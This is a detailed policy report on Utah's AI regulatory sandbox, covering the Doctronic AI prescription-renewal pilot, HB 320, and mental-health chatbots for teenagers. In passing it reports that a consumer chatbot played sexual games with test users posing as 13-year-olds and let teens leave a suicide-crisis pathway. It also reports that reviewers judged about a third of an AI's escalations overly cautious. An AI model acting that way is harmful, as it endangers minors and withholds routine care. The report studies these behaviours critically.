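# Utah's AI regulatory sandbox and the Libertas Institute: the criticisms, the replies and the evidence

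## How Utah waives rules for AI companies, and the part Libertas played

A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets a company offer a product for a limited time with some rules waived or relaxed, under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology ("fintech") in 2016, and more than 50 jurisdictions have since introduced their own, according to *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025), a National Taxpayers Union Foundation paper. Utah's Office of AI Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, has run a sandbox for artificial intelligence since 2024. When a state rule hinders an AI product, the company can ask the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement ("mitigation agreement"), a contract that gives that company alone temporary relief from named rules, on conditions. At least seven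 companies, all in health care or wellness, had signed one by October 2026.

The Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, promoted sandboxes in the state before the AI programme existed and now promotes them across the United States. Its role in the AI programme is harder to establish.

### Libertas and its sandboxes

The Libertas Institute's *Groundbreaking Regulatory Sandbox Law Scaling Across the Country* traces the institute's interest in regulatory sandboxes to Otmo, a company Alex Carter founded in 2017 to offer vehicle owners a cooperative version of the extended warranty. By its account, regulators did not know how to treat Otmo and sent Carter a cease-and-desist order, and he eventually closed the company. Libertas responded with a policy that would shield such firms from punitive action for up to two years. It presents the sandbox as something its Utah team developed,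 though the British sandbox was already running when Otmo opened.

Libertas has a stronger claim to have spread the idea of regulatory sandboxes. It says that it helped Utah create sandboxes for fintech, insurance and, under the court system, legal services, and then got the legislature to pass the country's first "universal" sandbox, open to every industry. Under that law (Utah Legislature, 2021), a regulatory relief office runs the programme, acts as go-between for businesses and agencies, and looks for rules that the state could waive, suspend or amend. Libertas also says it has helped over a dozen other states pass sandbox laws. Libertas is an advocacy group describing its own influence, and it doesn't say which bills it drafted and which it only supported.

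Libertas set out its general case for sandboxes to a Kansas Senate committee in March 2025. Empey (2025), the institute's senior director of state government affairs, argued that without a sandbox, a start-up facing an outdated rule must pay for lawyers or lobbyists, which many cannot afford. Trials also give legislators real examples of how a rule works, Empey argued, so that they can reform it, repeal it or write a better one. Empey said consumers are protected because officials reject obviously harmful applications and can expel a company that acts in bad faith, and because customers can still sue. Another benefit, according to Empey, is that some companies that approached a sandbox learned they could already operate legally without it.

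Utah's AI programme shares much of this design, including relief on application, a time limit and findings that go back to legislators. But the documents don't show that Libertas worked on the law that created it, SB 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). The bill names Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss as its sponsors. *About the Initiative*, a page from the state's Pro-Human AI Initiative, credits the same two legislators. Libertas's undated list of its own sandbox successes does not include the AI law. On this evidence, Libertas's connection to the law is limited to its model and its advocacy. It may also have advised privately, which bills and web pages seldom record.

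### From application to signed agreement

*Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's guide for health-care applicants, lists only three conditions for applying: a company must use AI in its business, have or intend to have customers in Utah, and have some prospect of benefiting from relief.

The legal test is stiffer. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as it now stands, the applicant must demonstrate five things:

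- the expertise to develop and use the product responsibly
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- potential substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks
- an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks
- limits on the scale, scope and length of the test that fit the risks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the third requirement more strictly than the statute does. Its *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says that the likely benefits must outweigh the risks, while a benefit that is merely possible could satisfy the statute.

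The process starts with an informal conversation and a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. If the office is interested, it brings in the relevant agencies and the applicant writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages or longer. This covers the product's clinical scope, its technical basis and the plan for managing risk. Office staff review it first, then outsiders with clinical, technical and public-health experience. The applicant then provides its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy, along with a demonstration or test version that staff probe for failures. After that, the parties settle the terms and sign.

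Clinical proposals also go to a working group of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, a group of clinicians that advises the state on licensing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, third-party evaluators will also review new proposals. The office can grant relief only if the head of the agency responsible for the rule also signs. In practice, that agency is most often the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses practitioners.

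The office may exempt the company from a rule, or keep the rule but cap the fines. It may allow a cure period, a set time (30 days in the office's example) in which the company can correct a violation before the state penalises it. It may also grant a safe harbour, which protects the company from state enforcement as long as it keeps to the standards it negotiated. A schedule to the agreement lists which of these the company gets. The office publishes the agreement with the extended proposal attached, minus confidential passages.

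All legal requirements stay in force unless the agreement expressly waives or modifies them. The office says the relief covers only state administrative enforcement. Patients can still sue for malpractice, privacy law applies as before, and the federal Food and Drug Administration keeps its authority over medical products and software.

An initial agreement can last up to 12 months. The office may grant two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years, and a company must request an extension at least 30 days before its agreement ends. The company sends the office monthly data, a fuller report each quarter and an annual report by the end of the eleventh month, in which it can request an extension or a change in the law. The office also expects a quarterly public report. Among other things, this report should compare how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI with how often they disagree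 with one another, which is a sensible baseline because clinicians don't always agree.

The office may end an agreement at any time, for any reason, and the company has no property right to stay in the program. A participant that breaks the law or its agreement risks immediate removal and the ordinary civil and criminal penalties. When the relief ends, the original rule applies again. The state does not endorse the products it admits and accepts no liability for them.

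### What legislators changed in 2026

Several of these terms are new and come from HB 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). The House passed it 69 to 0 and the Senate 28 to 0, and the governor signed it on 18 March 2026, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. It took effect on 6 May.

The bill requires the office to audit participants regularly, whereas the 2024 law only allowed it to set up extra cybersecurity audits for higher-risk products. Each agreement must now state any disclosures the company must make to consumers and the reporting that the audits will rely on. Legislators raised the maximum number of extensions from one to two. They also changed the programme's stated aim from encouraging the "development" of AI in the state to encouraging its "responsible deployment".

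HB 320 also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which a company, the office and the relevant public body clarify how an existing law applies to an AI product. This formalizes the benefit Empey had described in Kansas, where the company's real problem was uncertainty about the law. Courts, state-funded schools and universities, and local governments may now join both kinds of agreement, alongside state agencies.

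Some of the edits loosened the programme. The 2024 definition of relief covered the timing of restitution to users, cure periods, reduced fines and other tailored terms. The new definition begins with permission to use or deploy AI "despite a law or rule" that might impede it, and no longer mentions restitution. Agreements must still limit the scope of a test, and those limits "may include" the number of users and the area covered, but no longer have to. The office still publicly describes both limits as compulsory.

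More important for users, HB 320 repealed the section that required every participant to immediately report any incident involving consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorised use of data. Companies in the newest clinical pilots have a similar duty under their contracts. They must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full physician review. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and the office could agree to a weaker clause with the next applicant.

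SB 149 originally set the Act to be repealed on 1 May 2025. *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (Werner, 2024), updated in February 2026, reports that amendments in 2025 moved the date to 1 July 2027. HB 320 does not list the repeal provision among the sections it changed, so that date appears to stand. A 12-month agreement signed in autumn 2026 would outlast the Act unless legislators extend the Act again.

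### The agreements so far

The office has signed mitigation agreements with at least these companies:

- ElizaChat makes an app that schools can offer to teenagers to support their mental wellness. The Utah Department of Commerce announced this as the office's first agreement, and Digital Policy Alert dates the signing to 2 December 2024.
- Dentacor takes mobile dental care to shelters and recovery programmes. Under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor*, its hygienists may diagnose certain conditions for 12 months if an AI reading of the X-ray agrees with them, and a dentist takes the cases where it does not. Government Technology places the agreement in May 2025.
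- Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. It signed in October 2025, and the office announced the agreement on 6 January 2026, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.
- Legion Health uses AI to renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement on 8 April 2026.
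- August AI also handles prescription refills. The state had approved this pilot by early October 2026.
- Nolla Health's system diagnoses mild acne in adults and issues first prescriptions for creams and other topical drugs. Its approval became public at the same time.
- Expect Fitness, the third company in the October group, offers assessments and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the October pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports contracts with two health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back. This report does not count the two systems as recipients of relief because they may be evaluators. The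 state announced partnerships with outside evaluators alongside the new pilots.

The programme is open to any regulated field. The office says it has had a series of clinical products because health care is heavily regulated and because the tools can do things the rules did not anticipate.

### The record of earlier sandboxes

Seven companies in about two years is a modest number, but many American sandboxes have admitted fewer. Nabil reports that at least ten states created fintech sandboxes and that several had admitted no one by late 2021. Arizona and Hawaii were the most successful, with 11 and 16 firms admitted by November of that year. Over the same period, Hong Kong's sandbox admitted more than 200 firms and Britain's more than 100. In March 2025 Empey counted around forty participants across the fifteen states then running sandboxes, an average of fewer than three per state, but noted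 that many of the programmes were very new.

Utah's legal-services sandbox was the exception, admitting 31 firms within a year. The state's Supreme Court launched it in August 2020 to let firms owned by non-lawyers, and some other organisations, do work such as completing marriage, business and immigration forms. Nabil attributes that take-up to clear eligibility rules, broad access and regulators who stayed engaged. When the courts and the legislature later considered whether to keep funding the sandbox, the Libertas Institute urged them to rely on the programme's data and not on "hypotheticals and political rhetoric". Participation figures cannot settle that dispute, because they measure firms' interest and not what happened to clients.

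### Favouritism and scale

Some supporters of sandboxes also criticize Utah's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) praises Utah for giving one office a broad power to waive rules, because established interests can more easily block exemptions when legislators consider them one at a time. But it objects to the office granting waivers company by company, which risks preferential treatment and scales poorly because each waiver takes a good deal of paperwork. The foundation accepts this approach for pilots, but as data come in, it wants Utah to move to waivers tied to performance benchmarks, which could later guide permanent legislation. It concedes that defining the right standards for each use would be hard at first.

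Nabil makes a related argument about the SANDBOX Act, a federal bill that would let a White House office waive rules for AI companies for up to twelve years. If only the admitted firms escape a rule, their competitors must still pay to comply with it, and well-connected firms may gain a lasting advantage. Nabil would limit tests to one or two years, publish the selection criteria, and turn the findings into reforms that apply to every similar firm. Utah meets part of this standard. It publishes its agreements, and each year its AI office must report its findings and recommend legislation to a legislative committee. However, HB 320 raised the maximum term from two years to three.

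Libertas argues in its general case for sandboxes that wealthy companies can already lobby to change the law, and that a sandbox gives the same chance to founders who cannot. As an answer to the charge of favouritism, this is persuasive about who may apply but less persuasive about who can complete the process, since a clinical applicant needs a proposal of 20 to 50 pages and either malpractice cover for AI or the means to insure itself. On scale, the office says that agreements exist mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change, and that changing it for everyone is a job for the legislature or the responsible agency. That is close to the foundation's own view of pilots' purpose, but it leaves competitors waiting until someone acts on the evidence.

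The benchmarks the foundation has in mind already exist in some form. In the newest clinical pilots, a company can apply for lighter supervision only after reviewing physicians endorse at least 95% of its AI system's decisions. A competitor whose system reached the same figure would still have to negotiate its own agreement.

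## The AI prescription pilot and the charge of deregulation

Critics who call Utah's programme deregulation object both to what it waives and to who decides. They say an office for commerce and technology is setting aside protections that a specialist regulator would keep. The fullest test of this charge so far is the mitigation agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs.

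The head of the Division of Professional Licensing co-signed the agreement, so a specialist regulator did consent. But the division also belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the clinicians on the Medical Licensing Board can only advise it. The department did not sound neutral either. It announced the pilot in a release headed *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, then told the board three months later that it does not promote any private company.

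### What Utah waived

A patient verifies their identity and photographs the label or bottle of a drug they already take. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

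Utah law ordinarily reserves this decision for licensed clinicians. The contract, signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 but still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, makes four main concessions:

- The AI may authorise renewals, and the licensing division will not treat this as unlicensed practice.
- The system meets the telehealth law's duties on taking a clinical history and arranging referrals if it follows the procedures in Doctronic's own proposal.
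- The system need not keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, as telehealth providers must.
- The division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

The last of these goes furthest, because a physician can normally lose a licence over a prescription issued in their name. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract as signed. The office does not mention this clause when it lists later changes to the contract.

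The relief is otherwise narrow, covering only one kind of decision. "Deregulation" fairly describes the protection for named prescribers, but it fits the rest of the agreement less well, because Utah replaced the waived rules with contractual duties to report and submit to review.

### Three phases of physician review

Press accounts of the later phases conflict. Under the contract, physicians step back as follows:

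- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision, but only afterwards.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

The contract names several measures for judging the system, including its agreement rate (the share of its decisions that a reviewing physician endorses), but sets no pass mark for any of them. A company could therefore have reached the patient count with a mediocre record unless the office used its power to intervene.

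The office has since tightened this step. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group, and still needs the office's approval. The contract lists nine classes of drugs, from cardiovascular drugs to eye drops. If the new groups match those classes, moving the whole list to phase two would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, up from 250.

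### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision in which someone must check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, they warned, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

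The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They denied any financial interest in the outcome, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and criticized it for acting outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

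This answer was convincing about the immediate danger, because a physician already approved every renewal and suspending the system would have protected few patients. But it did not adequately address the later phases, which are the point of the pilot. Officials also did not dispute that they had launched the pilot without consulting the board.

Later events suggest that consultation would have helped. The reviewers who vetted the drug list before launch had some drugs removed but left in flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, the office proposed dropping flecainide and tightening the checks on several other drugs. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, are no longer on Doctronic's list.

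The office now discusses clinical proposals with the board's AI working group and consults outside clinicians and legal experts through its Clinical AI Advisory Network, but neither body has a veto.

### How much a safe renewal requires

The board and the office disagree about what standard of review the AI should have to match. The board described careful reassessment at every refill. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office described much less thorough practices, in which clinicians covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they cannot see. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The office argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain full health records would hold it to a standard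 that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet.

The office acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Emergency physicians can examine the patient, and local pharmacists may know the patient. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose can change with kidney function, blood pressure or mood. Dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected but do not reliably show a recent blood test, a new diagnosis or a hospital's advice to stop a drug.

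The office considered requiring either access to the patient's records or a free telehealth appointment, encouraging one or the other, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose encouragement, so Doctronic must recommend these steps and record why patients decline them. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor.

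Part of the office's reasoning is weak. It argued that mandatory records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, with a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. It also proposed a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone and a ban on automatic renewal of short steroid courses. These precautions are sensible, but they show that the list still included drugs for which recent clinical data matter.

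### Who answers for a mistake

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has objected that accountability is unclear and that physician review may become a rubber stamp.

The critics had a point about accountability. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might not have enforced those terms, but they could have discouraged an injured patient from suing. The office called for Doctronic to remove or revise them in May 2026, more than six months after it signed the agreement.

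The office now says its contracts forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. That ban, the insurance requirement and a licensed physician's name on every prescription give patients someone to sue. These measures do not restore the threat of professional discipline that the Doctronic contract removed for the named prescriber.

The rubber-stamp objection is harder to settle in advance, because a physician who sees a long run of correct recommendations may stop reading them closely. In the pilot's early data, the first reviewer rejected 9% of the AI's proposed renewals, which suggests that the physicians weren't approving them automatically. But those physicians knew they were testing a new system, and they may review less carefully once the work becomes routine.

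### Federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, commented on a newer pilot, run by Nolla Health, in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). She asked whether the system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before launch and received it. She also asked whether an AI may prescribe at all, or whether only licensed human physicians can.

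The office has said that the FDA keeps its authority, but companies cannot tell from this whether their products are lawful. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on federal regulators choosing not to act, which could change under a new administration or after a serious injury.

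### What the data show

Critics also complain that Utah deployed the system first and tested it afterwards. But Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, that compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deseret News (2026) reported the second figure, rounded to 99%, in its coverage of the launch.

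Neither figure measures performance on renewals. In an urgent-care visit, the clinician must diagnose a new complaint and decide how to treat it, whereas in a renewal the patient already has a prescription and the task is to notice the occasional patient for whom the drug has become unsafe. The treatment measure also seems easy to satisfy, since plans matched far more often than diagnoses did. And a system could match physicians on most renewals without catching any unsafe ones. If 95% of requests were safe, a system that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time.

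The pilot's own figures, which came out in May 2026, are more relevant. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The AI escalated the other 28% to a physician, and reviewers judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

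| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---:|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 655 |
| First physician disagrees, second agrees | 43 |
| Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates the request | 280 |
| Reviewers judge the escalation overly cautious | 87 |
| Reviewers do not judge it overly cautious | 193 |

The 97% figure favors the AI because it counts the AI as right if either of two physicians agrees with it. The 91% figure may understate the AI's performance, because physicians also disagree with one another. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for a board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves, and the disagreements generally carried mild risk. This is encouraging, though agreement between physicians doesn't guarantee that they are right.

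The 22 renewals that neither physician supported matter most for the later phases. In phase one, a physician can stop them before they reach the pharmacy. In phase three, physicians would review a sample of 5–10%, so they would see only one or two of them, and only after the patient could have collected the drug. Sampling can reveal that a system is getting worse, but it cannot catch most individual errors. Overcaution is a much smaller safety problem, but it limits how much time the system saves physicians, since more than a quarter of requests still go to a physician.

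The real number of cases was probably far below 1,000. The pilot was still in phase one on 21 April, and the original contract ended that phase at 250 patients. If the figures came from 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, about five of which neither physician would have supported. With so few cases, the true share of recommended renewals that neither physician would support could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

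The safety record has the same weakness. About three months after launch, the office wrote in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. If this covers 250 independent renewals with equal risk, it cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a serious incident rate of one in 84. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 250 renewals. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious incident.

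Even then, the result would apply to the AI and a physician working together, because a physician approved every renewal. It would also exclude harms that nobody reported or that took longer to appear. In a red-team test, outside specialists tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

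The office acknowledged in the same update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. It had heard of advantages such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. This order makes sense for safety, but it meant that nobody could yet say whether the pilot helped more patients stay on their medicines, the main reason for trying it.

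### The pilots since October 2026

Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October 2026. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the office decides whether to continue the pilot, but does not report a decision or give the pilot's current phase. An independent evaluation has begun and should include a check of the data Doctronic reports.

Outside auditing firms and academic health organisations will evaluate the health pilots that the state announced that month. They will examine records of the AI systems' decisions, with patients' identities removed, and stress-test the safeguards. This addresses a weakness in the first pilot, where much of the evidence came from the company being tested.

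Nolla's acne pilot goes beyond renewals to first prescriptions, but the risks are smaller than that sounds because the system can choose only from approved topical treatments and must block or escalate cases involving minors, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after the AI issues them to the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. The office describes a stricter start, with two independent physicians approving every prescription, but less frequent checks later, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third.

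Unlike Doctronic's original contract, the new framework sets a pass mark of 95% agreement. The system must also catch every case that its rules require it to stop. This second condition may be harder to meet, since Nolla already reports agreement above 96%. The other two companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, had not started their pilots by 8 October.

The state has also begun to turn the experiment into general law. On 24 November, the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that it would sort clinical AI into three classes:

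- Assistive systems make suggestions but take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- Directive systems act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Under the draft, meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's second and third phases would not meet that requirement. The draft would also hold companies responsible as health-care providers and give them no protection from malpractice claims, which is stricter than the rule Doctronic started under.

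## Mental-health chatbots under the sandbox

The criticism that Utah exposes users to harm is most serious for mental-health tools, because their users may be young or in crisis and may not recognise a bad answer. The state began its sandbox with one of these tools. Zach Boyd, director of the Office of AI Policy, says in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that the office focused on mental health first because the new applications worried the state.

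### ElizaChat and the licensing problem

ElizaChat's app talks with teenagers about their relationships, emotions and personal goals. The company describes the app as a coach and not a therapist, but the company cannot fully control what teenagers bring up. If the app engages in what Utah law calls the practice of mental health therapy, the company is doing something that requires a licence.

The December 2024 mitigation agreement gives ElizaChat a 30-day cure period for such lapses, TechBuzz News (2024) reported. The company must also connect the user with a licensed therapist, provide whatever support is needed to limit the effects, and have a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. The cure period delays only the state's penalty, not the response to a child in danger. The Utah Department of Commerce's *ElizaChat* page lists safeguards including immediate escalation of high-risk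 situations, parental consent, limits on topics, and privacy and anonymisation standards.

This relief is much narrower than what Doctronic received. Utah gave ElizaChat time to fix an accidental breach, but did not authorise its app to practise therapy. The company's chief executive, Dave Barney, nonetheless wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Testimonials* that the contract let it explore products "without fear of regulatory risk".

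ElizaChat was to start with trusted testers, including the office itself, then expand gradually into school districts and report regularly on performance, safety and outcomes. Boyd said in 2025 that the company was sharing data and that the office was learning from it. But the state's page on the pilot doesn't give the number of users, escalations or lapses into therapy, report any outcomes, or state whether the office extended the agreement after its first year.

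A school district in Highland Park, Illinois, planned to offer the app from May 2025. About a week before the start, 10 of its roughly 200 pupils aged 13 and 14 had signed up, according to The Record North Shore's *AI chat to support District 112 teens in pilot program* (2025). Ten pupils are too few to show whether the app handles emergencies well. Even if each pupil had a 10% chance of a crisis during the pilot, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them had one.

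The case for the programme rests on the evidence it gathers, so this is a poor public result for its first agreement. The office may have learned a lot privately, but parents, outside researchers and competing companies cannot check or use data they have not seen.

### The 2025 chatbot law

Officials can point to HB 452, which the Utah Legislature passed in 2025, as a different result. It set rules for mental-health chatbots across the state, whether or not their makers had joined the sandbox. Its sponsors, Moss and Cullimore, had also sponsored the law creating the office.

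HB 452 applies to chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. It covers them only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition. The law excludes tools that only play scripted material, such as guided meditations, or only match people with human therapists.

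The main duties are as follows:

- The chatbot must make clear that it is AI before a user first gets access, at the start of any conversation after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.
- The supplier may not sell users' health information or what they type, or share either with third parties. There are exceptions for health information that a provider requests with the user's consent, that the user asks to have sent to a health plan, or that a contractor needs to keep the chatbot working.
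- The chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself.

The Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation or take it to court. A court can also order the supplier to give up money it earned through the violation and pay that money to injured users. Each violation of a court or administrative order carries a penalty of up to $5,000. The law does not give users a new right to sue.

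It also gives suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct. To use it, a supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the Division of Professional Licensing, follow it, and keep records of the chatbot's underlying models and training data. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the supplier responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The policy must also describe how the supplier tests the chatbot, before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human.

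A company would struggle to prove that it had met that last standard. But filing is voluntary, and the law does not require the division to approve policies or examine test results. The state might therefore scrutinise the testing only after something had gone wrong and the company had to prove its defence. The defence covers only licensing cases, so even a good policy would not protect a company that broke the rules on disclosure, data or advertising.

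HB 452 does meet one objection to the sandbox. Only ElizaChat received the 30-day cure period, but any supplier can use the new defence. The Foundation for American Innovation and Nabil both wanted this move from a private waiver to a general rule.

It is less clear that the sandbox's trials produced the law. The office began consulting local health providers, national mental-health companies and start-ups soon after it opened in 2024, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. It also wrote a 54-page guidance letter on AI in mental health. But Utah enacted HB 452 in March 2025, less than four months after signing with ElizaChat and before the small Illinois pilot was due to start. The law is better evidence that the office can consult widely and advise legislators than that it can turn trial results into policy.

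### How safe the chatbots are

HB 452 has no special rules for minors, although the sandbox's first product was for teenagers. The most relevant safety test is a May 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's use of technology, and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab. Researchers set up test accounts to see whether five apps detected signs of conditions such as depression and psychosis, assessed their severity and directed users to help (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*).

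The two school apps did far better than the consumer apps. The researchers rated Sonar, in which pupils text human coaches who get suggestions from AI, as minimal risk. They rated Alongside, a chatbot that alerts school staff to high-risk conversations, as low risk, though it struggled to spot eating disorders. Two of the three consumer apps disappeared from the app store during the assessment. The researchers rated the third, Wysa, "unacceptable". Among other failures, it played adult sexual games with test users posing as 13-year-olds and let teenagers leave its suicide-crisis pathway without follow-up.

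Wysa replied that the researchers had tested its free adult app, not the version it sells to schools. That is a fair point about the school product but a weaker defence of the free app, because the researchers found that the consumer apps did not enforce their own age limits.

ElizaChat was not among the apps tested. Like Alongside, it is designed to refer serious cases to adults, so the result is mildly encouraging, but the sample included only two school apps. ElizaChat's safety also depends on how often it recognises serious cases, since it cannot refer those it misses. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the consumer apps caught obvious distress but often missed hints scattered over several exchanges, which a human counsellor could piece together.

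Evidence that these tools improve teenagers' mental health is thinner. Manatt, Phelps & Phillips' *AI use in mental health* notes that some studies have found improved symptoms among users of therapy chatbots. But Ryan McBain, a health researcher at the RAND Corporation, did not consider Alongside's own data robust enough, according to *Should AI Chatbots Help Students With Their Mental Health?* (2025). Stanford researchers found in 2025 that language models expressed stigma towards people with mental-health conditions and responded inappropriately to some critical conditions. They concluded that the models "should not replace therapists", in work quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Passes Committee*.

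Utah replies that ElizaChat does not replace counsellors. The state argues that help is scarce, especially for young people, and that an app may reach pupils earlier and steer them towards care. The best argument for the pilot comes from the Highland Park superintendent, who said that pupils would otherwise turn to general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media found that three in ten teenagers had used an AI mental-health app and that even more had sought such support from general-purpose chatbots, which did badly in its earlier tests. A supervised school app could therefore be better than what many pupils already use, even if it is worse than a counsellor.

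The argument works only if the app draws pupils away from riskier tools or reaches those who would otherwise get no help. If it mainly replaces conversations with a counsellor or parent, it could leave pupils worse off. The pilot could have tested this by asking pupils where else they sought help and following up on those it referred, but the state has not said whether it did.

### Illinois's ban

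A stricter Illinois law, signed in August 2025, prohibits using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support, according to Open Minds' *Illinois House Bill 1806 Wellness & Oversight For Psychological Resources Act*. Nevada also forbids AI systems to provide mental-health care or claim that they can, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports further restrictions in those two states in 2026.

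Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, called the Illinois law a "near lockout" that prevents gradual, responsible deployments from earning public trust. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* contrasts his view with that of Ohio legislator Cockley, who said people need ready access to resources but human care must remain the standard.

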